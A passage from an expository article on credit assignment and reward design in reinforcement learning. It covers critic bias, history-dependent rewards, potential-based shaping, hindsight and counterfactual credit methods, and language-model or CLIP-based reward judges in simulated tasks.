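A first-arrival reward avoids this noise even if the rollout continues. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so its update needs only the rewards that follow it, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the reward-to-go. The return $G_t$ already counts only these rewards. No reward arrives after step 10, so every later action has a weight of exactly 0. For a plain policy gradient, moving the reward to the right step is therefore enough, and ending the rollout there has no further benefit.

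Another remedy leaves the reward at the end and subtracts a *baseline*, a reference value that depends on the state but not on the action. By the identity above, this changes nothing on average; *Reinforcement Learning* gives the derivation. Actor-critic methods use the critic's value estimate as the baseline, and *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this usually lowers the variance. If the critic has correctly learned that an agent that has been to the key will receive $0.99^{30-t}$, subtracting its estimate leaves 0 and the noise disappears.

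This assumes that the check at the end is accurate. If more wandering makes a translator more likely to leave the key out of its description, the later actions do affect the reward, and the agent will learn to act in ways that keep the key in the description.

### How a critic turns the noise into a systematic error

The critic can remove the noise only if its value estimate can depend on whether the agent has visited the key. Suppose its input shows only the agent's position and direction. An agent beside the blue ball may have visited the key first, in which case its reward is certain, or it may have gone straight to the ball. The critic gives both cases the same value, an average over all the rollouts that pass through that state.

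This average is still safe to use as a baseline, because any function of the state is. But it can mislead the policy when the algorithm replaces the later part of the return with the critic's estimate, as Dreamer does. Suppose an agent hasn't been to the key and is running short of time. It can continue towards the key, for an expected return of 0.4, or step over to the blue ball, from which it can no longer reach the key in time. Going to the ball would give this agent a return of 0. But if 60% of the rollouts that pass the ball have already been to the key, and have an expected return of about 0.9 at that point, the critic will estimate the value at 0.54. Because this is higher than 0.4, the policy learns to go to the ball.

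More experience of the same kind won't correct this, because 0.54 is the true average for that mixture of rollouts. As more agents go to the ball without having visited the key, the average falls, which may limit the error. But nothing guarantees that the policy will settle on the right choice.

A closely related problem arises when the critic receives the simulator's full state but the policy relies on a history of observations. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) shows that a value based on the state alone is generally ill-defined in that setting and, even when well defined, is generally a biased estimate of the value given the history. The damage varies with the task and isn't always serious. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to teams of agents and proves that the biased values lead to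 biased policy gradients.

Stored experience can introduce another error. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) analyses a critic that learns from rewards given at the end of an interval, using data from several earlier versions of the policy. The critic then credits the last action with reward that earlier steps produced. Suppose an old policy reached the key in 10% of rollouts and usually turned left at the end, while a newer one reached it in 90% and usually turned right. In the pooled data, a final right turn appears far more valuable than a left turn, although neither has any effect. If all the data came from a single policy, this difference would vanish, because the last action would be independent of the earlier steps.

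Barker and Leonetti generate new rollouts from the current policy for every update, which should avoid the problem with pooled data. It is less clear whether their critic can distinguish rollouts with different histories. Dreamer's running memory could record a visit to the key, but its losses only train it to keep information that helps predict observations. The translator doesn't need any single state to record the visit either, because it receives the whole sequence of latent states. If the memory does lose this information, a late reward could cause problems beyond slower learning.

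### Rewards that depend on history

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. A first-arrival reward breaks this assumption because it also depends on whether the agent has already visited the key. The agent earns 1 for standing in front of the key on its first visit and 0 on its second.

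Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, gave a general method for such rewards. They write each reward as a formula in a logic with operators for the past, such as "previously", "at some time so far" and "always so far". The program pays the reward in every state where the formula is true. They point out that even the simple goal of reaching some condition $G$ can mean several things:

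- "$G$ holds now" pays at every step the agent spends at the goal, which encourages it to stay there.
- "$G$ holds now and never held before" pays once, at the first arrival.
- "$G$ has held at some time so far" pays at the arrival and at every later step, wherever the agent goes.
- "$G$ holds now and didn't hold in the last $k$ steps" pays for repeated visits but not for staying.

A person who types "go to the red key" probably means the second of these, but the sentence doesn't rule out the others.

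The logic also covers goals that are already true at the start. For "stay away from the blue ball", a program can check at the last step that the agent has kept away throughout. A reward at the end makes sense because the agent might still fail before then. The alternative is to penalize the first violation, so the agent learns sooner which step went wrong.

Bacchus and colleagues make such rewards usable by ordinary learning algorithms by adding a label to each state that records the relevant part of the history. They find the labels by working backwards. If the agent is at the key now, the formula "at the key now and never before" is true only if "never at the key so far" was true one step earlier. Going back another step produces the same condition again, so one bit of memory is enough. The BabyAI room has 256 combinations of position and direction, so the new problem has at most 512 states.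 The end-of-horizon reward also depends on the step number, which would raise the maximum to 15,872.

Bacchus and colleagues prove that each policy for the enlarged problem has the same value as the corresponding history-dependent policy for the original one, so an optimal policy for the enlarged problem is also optimal for the original. But the memory can grow quickly. A reward that depends on whether some condition held exactly $n$ steps ago needs $2^n$ labels, because the program has to store whether the condition held at each of the last $n$ steps. For $n = 10$, that is 1,024 versions of every state.

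*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes what can happen without the memory. A robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has ordered it. If its state doesn't record the order, the robot may learn to make coffee all the time or never, depending on how often people order and how much the coffee costs to make. Adding a single variable to the state to record whether an order is outstanding solves the problem.

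Ending the rollout on arrival makes the extra bit unnecessary for a goal like "go to the red key". If no rollout continues past the first visit, the critic only learns about states in which the agent has not yet reached the key, so the bit would always be 0. Ending the rollout has no benefit for a plain policy gradient with a first-arrival reward, but it can prevent a systematic error in a method with a critic.

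It doesn't help with a goal like "go to the red key, then the blue ball", where the agent has to continue after the first part. Researchers handle such goals with a *reward machine*, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. The machine starts in a stage called "nothing done", where visiting the ball has no effect. Visiting the key moves it to "key done", and visiting the ball from there gives the reward and ends the task. The policy and the critic receive the current stage along with the state. A translator that describes the rollout so far could in principle supply the events that move the machine forward, but a mistaken sentence would put the machine in the wrong stage for the rest of the rollout.

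### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

A first-arrival reward still gives the agent nothing until it reaches the goal. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping* that is easy to get wrong. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a short road, where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, the bicycle can go forward and back indefinitely and gain 1 from each round trip. Klassen also quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whose simulated cyclist received rewards for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

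Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a score for every state, and adds this reward to each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

On Klassen's road, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and no discounting, a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3. The total reward for a round trip is then −2, the same as without shaping.

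The theorem states that the optimal policies are the same with and without the shaping reward. To prove it, we can add up the shaping rewards over a trajectory that stops at state $s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each state between the first and the last appears twice, once with $+\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ when the agent arrives and once with $-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If $\Phi(s_N)$ is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If the trajectory never ends, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero as $N$ grows, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

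The condition on the last state is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent one step away, in a state with potential 0, gets $1000\gamma$ for reaching the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for reaching the second, so it chooses the wrong one whenever $\gamma$ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ proposes setting the potential to 0 wherever a trajectory stops, including when it runs out of time. The same state can keep its normal potential in trajectories that pass through it.

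In the 31-step example, if the final potential is not set to 0, an agent that fails to reach the key but finishes in a state with potential 0.9 would keep about 0.67 of unearned return. But if a critic estimates the return from steps beyond the horizon, as in Dreamer, the trajectory doesn't really end there. The critic's learned values are already lower by $\Phi(s_N)$, so setting the potential to 0 as well would subtract it twice.

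Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, is safe in the cases their theorem covers.)

The choice of potential can greatly affect the speed of learning but doesn't change the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting with different *Q-values*, which are estimates of the return for each action in each state. A potential is therefore a kind of initial guess. The ideal guess would be the true value of each state under the best policy, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that finding those values means solving the task.

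A potential based on a rough guess can work well. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, as Klassen describes it, a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimate the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential is the negative of that estimate. In another grid, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state records which flags the agent has collected, which makes the reward well defined and also allows the potential to rise with each flag.

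For a goal in words, the similarity between an image and the sentence could serve as the potential. The agent would then no longer collect reward at every step it spends in front of the blue ball. It would gain reward on arrival and lose it later, so even an inaccurate similarity score would leave the best policy unchanged. An inaccurate score can still slow learning by pointing the agent in the wrong direction.

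Shaping can't correct a fault in the reward it supplements. If a designer adds it to an end-of-horizon reward, the return from the start state is $0.740 - \Phi(s_0)$ whether the agent arrives at step 5 or step 20, so the agent still gains nothing by arriving sooner. Shaping rewards also can't define a goal by themselves, because they add up to the same total for every policy, so some other part of the system has to detect success reliably.

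### Why paying for raw progress encourages lingering

A simpler idea is to pay the agent for each increase in a progress score, $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. This differs from potential-based shaping only by a missing $\gamma$, but it changes what the agent learns to do. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, work out the total for a task that continues indefinitely. Each state's score again appears twice, now with a weight of $\gamma^{t-1}$ on arrival and $-\gamma^t$ on departure. The two no longer cancel, and what remains is

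$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The starting score is fixed, so the agent maximises the discounted sum of its later scores. In effect, it receives a small reward for every step it spends in a high-scoring state, whether or not it is still making progress. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each further step at a score of 0.9 adds 0.009 before discounting.

This matters most when finishing the task involves a risk. Suppose a robot has brought a plug close to its socket, for a score of 0.9. If it tries to insert the plug, it succeeds 80% of the time and the score rises to 1. Otherwise it drops the plug out of reach and the score falls to 0.2 for good. An attempt is worth $0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.7 = -0.06$, while holding still is worth 0, so the robot will learn to hold the plug near the socket forever. Trying would be worthwhile only if the success rate were above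 87.5%. If the robot instead received a reward of 1 only for completing the task, the attempt would be worth 0.8.

Tan and colleagues combine a completion reward with potential-based shaping, and without the shaping their robots succeeded less than half as often. If the episode ends after the attempt and the final potential is 0, the attempt is worth $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$ and holding still forever is worth −0.9, so the difference is still 0.8. Both parts of the formula contribute to this result. Adding a completion reward of 1 to the raw increases would also have made the attempt the better choice for this robot, but it would have left the bias towards high-scoring states in place, and a riskier final step could still have made holding still the better choice.

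### Sparse rewards and missing information

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) argues against the common view that credit assignment is difficult because rewards are *sparse*, meaning that most steps earn nothing. Adding a constant such as 0.1 to the reward at every step makes the reward no longer sparse, but it gives the agent no new information about which actions matter.

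The argument holds only if all rollouts have the same length. If the rollout ends when the agent reaches the key, a constant reward of 0.1 per step gives the agent a higher return for arriving later. In the 31-step example, the starting return would be about 1.54 for arriving at step 5, 2.72 for arriving at step 20, and 2.68 for never arriving.

Arumugam and colleagues propose measuring how much the agent's actions reveal about its return $Z$:

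$$\mathcal{I}(A;Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(Z \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the distribution of returns after a particular action differs from the distribution of returns averaged over all the actions the policy might take in that state. If it is close to zero on average, the returns give almost no information about which action was better. A task is called *information-sparse* when this holds for every policy the agent might start with.

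The timing example shows that two equally sparse rewards, each given once per rollout, can differ on this measure. Suppose a left turn at the start leads to the key at step 10, a right turn leads there at step 20, and the agent chooses between them at random. Under the end-of-horizon rule, both turns give a return of 0.740, so the return provides no information about the choice. Under the first-arrival rule, the return is 0.904 for a left turn and 0.818 for a right turn, so it provides 1 bit of information, enough to identify the turn. However, the measure does not account for the size of the difference, and a gap of 0.086 could still be hard to detect among other sources of variation.

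Better reward timing helps little when an agent almost never succeeds. If one action leads to the key in 2% of rollouts and the other in 1%, and all successes earn the same return, the choice of action carries only about 0.001 bits of information about the return. With success rates of 90% and 30%, it carries about 0.3 bits. A potential based on the distance to the key can help early on, because nearly every move changes the distance and therefore the immediate reward.

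## Methods that give credit only to actions that caused the outcome

If an agent reaches the red key at step 10 of a 31-step rollout, an end-of-horizon reward also credits the wandering that follows. Several methods try to avoid this by estimating how much each action changed the outcome. Researchers developed most of them for delayed rewards in general and tested them on rewards written in code, but many would also work with a reward computed from a sentence.

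### Comparing an action's probability before and after the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from a finished rollout and look back. Their *hindsight probability* $h(a \mid s, y)$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it later reached outcome $y$. Dividing it by the policy's ordinary probability gives a ratio. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the factor by which the action raised the chance of the outcome:

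$$\frac{h(a \mid s, y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(y \mid s, a)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

Suppose the agent is at a junction where it turns left or right with probability 0.5 each, and only a left turn leads to the key. Every rollout that reached the key includes the left turn, so the ratio for left is 1/0.5 = 2 and the ratio for right is 0. After reaching the key, the agent again turns left or right with equal probability, but this turn doesn't affect the outcome. Half of the successful rollouts have a left turn at this point, so the ratio for left is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

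The algorithm multiplies each later reward by the ratio minus 1. A reward of 1 counts as +1 for the left turn at the junction, −1 for the right turn, and 0 for either turn after the arrival. Since half of all rollouts succeed, the averages at the junction are +0.5 and −0.5. These are correct, because a left turn earns 1, a right turn earns 0 and the policy earns 0.5 on average. If the success rates were 90% after a left turn and 30% after a right turn, the ratios would be 1.5 and 0.5.

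The system has to learn the hindsight probabilities, which it does by training a classifier on finished rollouts to predict which action the agent took, given a state and a later outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this can be much easier than learning a model of the environment, since there are usually far fewer actions than states. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains that the method also needs a separate estimate of the immediate reward, because the ratio covers only what happens later. The system also has to update the classifier as the policy changes, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) lists learning the classifier from limited data among the open practical questions.

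The state also has to show whether the agent has already been to the key. Suppose half of the agents passing through a cell have already been to the key and are certain of their reward, while the other half still need to turn left to reach it. If the classifier can't distinguish the two groups, left turns appear in two thirds of the successful rollouts, and the ratio is 1.33. Agents that have already been to the key then get credit for turning left, even though the turn doesn't affect their reward. A single bit of memory would fix this, as it does for a critic.

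Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on three very small tasks, with 100 runs of each. In one, the first choice determined the final reward, but the states in between all looked the same and gave random rewards. The state-based version described above performed best as the noise increased. A version that conditions on the total return did only about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it had to model the noise. In another task, the researchers hid the state that the action led to. The state-based version failed there, but the return-based version still beat the policy gradient.

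### When the outcome records irrelevant actions

An irrelevant turn gets a ratio of 1 only if the outcome contains no information about it. Suppose the outcome is the full state at step 30, and the agent's exact position in that state reveals that it turned left at step 12. Every rollout that ends in that state includes that left turn, so the hindsight probability is 1, the ratio is 2, and the irrelevant turn gets as much credit as the turn at the junction.

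*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proves that if each sequence of actions leads to a different state, a slightly simplified version of the method is identical to REINFORCE. It points out that images, continuous positions and partial observations nearly meet this condition because they contain so much detail. Dreamer's latent states probably do too, since Dreamer updates its running memory from the previous action.

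Their alternative, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), replaces the state with a *rewarding outcome* $u$, which needs to contain only enough information to predict the reward. The contribution of an action is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

If $u$ is only the reward, the agent's final position no longer matters. Half of the rewarded rollouts include a left turn at step 12, so that turn's contribution is 0.

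Meulemans and colleagues proved that the resulting policy gradient is correct on average if the probabilities are exact and $u$ fully predicts the reward. They also showed that using the reward itself as $u$ gives the least noise, at least in a simplified case where only the last step has a reward and only the first action can be changed. For a goal in words, the obvious choice of $u$ is the yes-or-no result of the entailment check. The whole description would be worse, because a sentence that mentions both the key and the blue ball also records the detour to the ball.

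The main test of COCOA used a one-dimensional track. The agent can pick up a key at the first step, then collects apples with varying rewards, and finally reaches a door that it can open with the key to get a treasure. With a distance of 100 between key and door, and given the exact probabilities, COCOA solved the task almost immediately. Hindsight credit assignment did barely better than REINFORCE. It treated picking up the key as a cause of every later apple, because the state shows whether the agent has the key. COCOA also learned faster than the alternatives when neural networks had to estimate the probabilities, and increasing the distance hurt its performance little.

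But COCOA did noticeably worse when one kind of apple had the same reward as the treasure, because it could no longer distinguish the two. A version that used learned features of the rewarding object still performed well. An agent with several language goals that each give a reward of 1 would face the same problem, although the goal sentence could be the feature that distinguishes them.

Meulemans and colleagues also found that return-based hindsight credit assignment is biased in many relevant environments. Its formula multiplies the return by $1 - \pi/h$, which requires that every action sometimes occurs with every return. This condition fails when an action is strictly necessary. In the junction example, a right turn never leads to a return of 1, so the formula gives the right turn an average of 0 instead of −0.5.

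Rare success is also a problem for COCOA. When $u$ is the reward, the classifier can learn only from rollouts that earned one, so an agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts provides very little data. The researchers suggest estimating contributions from rollouts generated by a learned world model, which would suit an agent like Dreamer, but they leave this for future work.

### Separating skill from luck

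A hindsight ratio measures how an action changes the chance of success on average, but in any one rollout the agent may have been lucky. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, raises this objection to HCAPO, a method that analyses an agent's finished episodes without rerunning them.

Separating an action's effect from luck requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently but had the same luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* approximates this with a baseline that depends on what happened later in the rollout. A network learns a summary of those later events that helps predict the return but contains no information about the action. Subtracting the predicted return from the actual return then removes much of the luck but keeps the action's effect.

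Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, rerun the rollout in a simulator instead. They use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and treat the actions as the players. For any set $Z$ of steps, the program draws new actions at those steps from a *baseline policy*, which during training is the agent's own current policy, and reruns the rollout. The quantity $f(Z)$ is the original return minus the return of the rerun. The credit for step $t$ of a $T$-step rollout is its average effect on $f$ when it joins the set:

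$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\Big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\Big]$$

The weights are the same as if the steps joined one at a time in random order.

Suppose the agent has to turn left and then step forward to reach the key, and its third action makes no difference. The baseline policy makes each of the two necessary choices with probability 0.5. In a successful rollout, replacing either necessary action makes the rerun fail half the time, so $f$ is 0.5. Replacing both makes it fail three quarters of the time, so $f$ is 0.75. The left turn adds 0.5 if it joins the set of replaced actions before the step forward and 0.25 if it joins after, for an average of 0.375. The step forward also gets 0.375, and the third action gets 0. The credits add up to 0.75, which is the actual return of 1 minus the baseline policy's average return of 0.25.

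Li and colleagues set out four requirements for causal credit:

- An action that had no effect on the outcome gets no credit.
- An action that did affect the outcome gets some.
- Of two actions with equal effects, the one that the baseline policy would have taken anyway gets less.
- With the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more.

They argue that their credits meet all four, but their proof of the second overlooks that an action's positive and negative effects in different sets can cancel out.

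A 31-step rollout has more than two billion sets of steps, so the program samples a few, favouring very small and very large ones. Each rerun helps to estimate the credit for every step. Wherever the rerun has the same state and action as the original, the program reuses the recorded random events, so luck affects both returns equally and cancels out. Where the state or action differs, the program draws new random events, whose effects don't cancel out.

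Li and colleagues also claim that replacing the returns with these credits leaves the average policy update unchanged, but their proof doesn't establish this. The proof multiplies the sum of all the credits by the sum of all the score functions, while their formula multiplies each action's score function only by that action's own credit, and the results can differ. In the example, if each choice has its own parameter, the average update for the step forward is about 0.094 instead of 0.125. The update still points in the right direction, so the difference may do little harm in practice.

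Their training method, φ-PPO, adds the credits to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. The researchers first tested it on a 100-step task where the agent's first action chooses between a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward. They ran each condition 50 times. Several existing methods did as well as φ-PPO or better without further noise, but φ-PPO did best when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward.

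In another 100-step task, only the first action mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. φ-PPO succeeded in every run, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for ordinary PPO. With few relevant actions and a lot of noise, these tasks closely match the conditions in which Li and colleagues expect their method to help.

A third task required up to 25 correct actions in a row and offered a smaller reward for giving up at any point. Every run began with one successful example in memory. All the existing methods failed once the chain reached 15 steps. φ-PPO continued to learn, although its performance fell on the longest chains. φ-PPO failed without a memory that more often replays the rollouts with the largest credits.

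Rerunning each rollout once doubles the number of simulator steps per episode, but φ-PPO needed less than a quarter as many episodes. On the chain task, which used 16 reruns per rollout, φ-PPO needed fewer episodes but didn't save simulator steps overall.

The credits also depend on the baseline policy. Li and colleagues calculated them for a 13-step solution to a small maze where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. With a random baseline, nearly every step got similar credit, since a mistake anywhere could prevent success. With a baseline that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them anyway.

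The method requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and a physical robot doesn't have one. A world model could supply the reruns, and checking whether each rerun met a language goal at the end would take only one translation. But changing an action would also change Dreamer's running memory, so the rerun would rarely return to the recorded latent states and little of the luck would cancel out. Li and colleagues didn't test world models or goals expressed in words.

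Similar comparisons exist for language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes C3, which estimates the credit for one turn of a conversation by replacing that turn with a default and subtracting the resulting reward from the original reward. This estimate depends on which default the designer picks and which model continues the conversation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead removes a whole agent. When a "Thinker" does preparatory work for a solver, the Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the solver earns alone.

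### Removing rewards that the agent cannot influence

Some of the noise in a reward comes from parts of the world that no action can affect. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns more reward for a faster trip to the office. Traffic affects the travel time more than the choice of route does, so the car needs many trips to learn which route is better.

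They call a part $x$ of the state *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. If the reward is a sum of an exogenous part and a part that the agent can influence,

$$r = r_{\text{exo}}(x) + r_{\text{end}}(e, x, a)$$

where $e$ is the rest of the state, the value of any state splits in the same way. The policy can't change the exogenous value, so any policy that is optimal for $r_{\text{end}}$ is also optimal for the full reward.

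Removing $r_{\text{exo}}$ usually reduces the number of trials needed, which grows in proportion to the variance of the return. If the exogenous part of the return has a variance of 4 and the rest a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the agent needs a fifth as many trials without the exogenous part. But if the two parts tend to move in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and removing one can make learning slower. With $B_x$ for the exogenous part of the return and $B_e$ for the rest, removal helps when

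$$\mathrm{Var}[B_x] > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}[B_x, B_e]$$

Often nobody knows in advance which variables are exogenous. Dietterich and colleagues' algorithms therefore search recorded experience for combinations of state variables whose next values don't appear to depend on the action or on the remaining variables. A linear regression then predicts the reward from those combinations, and the agent learns from the part of the reward that the regression doesn't predict.

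One test of this used a simulator built from five days of hourly data from a 105-cell mobile phone network. The agent set a threshold that determines when phones switch frequency bands, and its reward fell as more users had low bandwidth. With the exogenous part of the reward removed, learning converged in 165 steps. By then, the same algorithm with the full reward had made 73% of the improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up. In an artificial task designed to violate the condition above, removing the true exogenous reward slowed learning, as the theory predicts.

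This method could help when a similarity score rises and falls with the daylight in a robot's camera images. It fits yes-or-no goals less well. If the goal is "the door is open" and either the robot or a person might open it, the reward isn't a sum of two parts, because it is still 1 when both push the door. The method also wouldn't remove the credit for wandering after a visit to the key, because the agent controls where it wanders. The experiments used only numerical rewards.

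### Dividing a final reward among the steps

Another approach spreads the final reward over the rollout before the agent learns from it. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) is an influential early example. Li and colleagues describe it as training a recurrent network to predict the total return from the steps so far, then crediting each step with the change in the prediction. If the prediction climbs from 0.3 to 0.6 as the agent approaches the key and is 1 from the arrival onwards, the approach earns 0.3, the arrival earns 0.4 and the wandering earns nothing. The system has in effect learned something close to a first-arrival reward from a reward given at the end. But the prediction also jumps when the agent is merely lucky, and the step where that happens gets the credit.

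The network must learn what matters in the state from only one number per episode. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to narrow down what matters. Given a description of the task and an explanation of each number in the state, GPT-4o writes a program that scores several aspects of performance at each step. To reduce errors, it writes several versions and combines them into an improved one. The system runs the code on random states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the code works.

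A second, ordinary neural network $f_\psi$ converts the scores into a reward for each step. It learns by making the rewards add up to the return $R(\tau)$ of the whole episode:

$$\min_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{t} f_\psi(\phi(s_t,a_t))\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the program GPT-4o wrote. The experiments included simulated walking, running, reaching and standing up, with a single reward at the end of each episode. Qu and colleagues report better credit assignment than earlier methods and, in some tasks, better policies than those an agent learned from the true reward at every step. The improvement over the true reward suggests that the language model contributed useful knowledge of its own, since the other methods had at most the same numbers to learn from.

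However, fitting a sum doesn't show which states caused the outcome, so a state can receive a reward merely because it tends to appear in successful episodes. The sum is also poorly suited to a goal like "go to the red key", unless the network can tell a first visit from a later one. The language model received each task as text, but the return came from the simulator, so these experiments don't test a reward derived from language.

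CALM (Credit Assignment with Language Models) comes closer to crediting only the actions that caused the outcome. In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), a language model breaks a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key and unlocking a door. The model then reads a text picture of the game before and after a single action and judges whether that action completed a subgoal. If it did, the agent gets an extra reward.

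Pignatelli and colleagues tested the judgments but didn't train an agent on them. They collected 256 single actions from a random policy in a two-room game, chosen so that each subgoal appeared equally often, and compared the models' answers with a person's. The prompt gave the overall goal as winning the game, and some versions also listed the subgoals. The researchers consider the results promising but preliminary. They used open-weight models that fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so the models available in late 2026 would probably do better.

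Even perfect judgments of this kind wouldn't guarantee correct credit. An agent that picks up the key and never goes to the door still earns the extra reward for the key. If "go to the key" is one of the subgoals, the agent can also walk away and come back to earn that reward again, since the model is given only one action at a time. The extra rewards aren't potential-based shaping, so they can change which policy is best. Someone would have to train an agent on these rewards to find out how often that happens.

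## Simulator studies of rewards computed from images and a goal sentence

Training an agent on a judge's outputs is a harder test of the judge than a set of sample questions, because the agent will return to any situation that earns a reward, including those where the judge is wrong. Several groups have run this test in simulators since 2018, using judges that compare a goal sentence with what the agent observes or does, without using a world model's latent states. Some of the resulting agents almost matched agents trained on the extrinsic reward, while others did worse than agents with no language reward.

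### Judges trained on examples

Bahdanau and colleagues trained a classifier on instructions and goal states as part of a method they call AGILE, in which the classifier and the agent learn together from images of a grid. The AGILE agent learned faster than an actor-critic agent that had the programmed reward but no extra reward-prediction task.

It seems odd that an agent could learn better from a learned reward model than from the correct reward. In the first 20 million steps, between 20% and 50% of the model's rewards were false positives, depending on how many of the agent's states served as negative examples. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these mistakes helped by giving the agent something to learn from early on, and that the model became stricter as training went on. They didn't test this explanation separately.

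The judge also remained useful when the instructions or the environment changed. The agent did as well on the 10% of instructions that the researchers held back from training as on the rest. When they made red squares immovable, success on instructions involving red squares fell from 98% to 52%, and further training with the same frozen judge raised it to 69.3%. A harder task had 36 instructions for building shapes and no programmed reward. People inspected 200 episodes and counted 58% as successes. The rate was 92% with four blocks on the grid but 24% with eight, because blocks of the wrong colour got in the way.

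In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) added a language reward to the extrinsic reward in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of ladders, ropes and skulls in which rewards are rare. Online workers described three-second clips of human play, and the researchers trained a network called LEARN on 6,870 of these descriptions.

LEARN doesn't look at the screen. Its input is a vector $f_t$ that records how often the agent has used each of the 18 possible actions. The network outputs the probability $p_R$ that these actions match the instruction and the probability $p_U$ that they don't, and the difference serves as a potential:

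$$\phi(f_t) = p_R(f_t) - p_U(f_t), \qquad R_{\text{lang}} = \gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1})$$

For "climb down the ladder", the potential increases as the agent presses "down" more often. The potential depends on past actions, so the proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged requires adding the action counts to the state.

Across 15 tasks, agents with the language reward completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents with the extrinsic reward alone. That is 69% more, although Goyal and colleagues report 60%. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one. On that task, LEARN performed poorly on descriptions such as "jump once then down", probably because players usually jump while moving left or right. But none of the final policies was significantly worse than those learned with the extrinsic reward alone, as we'd expect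 from potential-based shaping.

### Similarity scores from pretrained models

AGILE and LEARN both needed examples from the environment where they would be used. CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained on captioned pictures, offered a way to avoid collecting such examples. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) began with a simple reward, the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the current image and the goal sentence.

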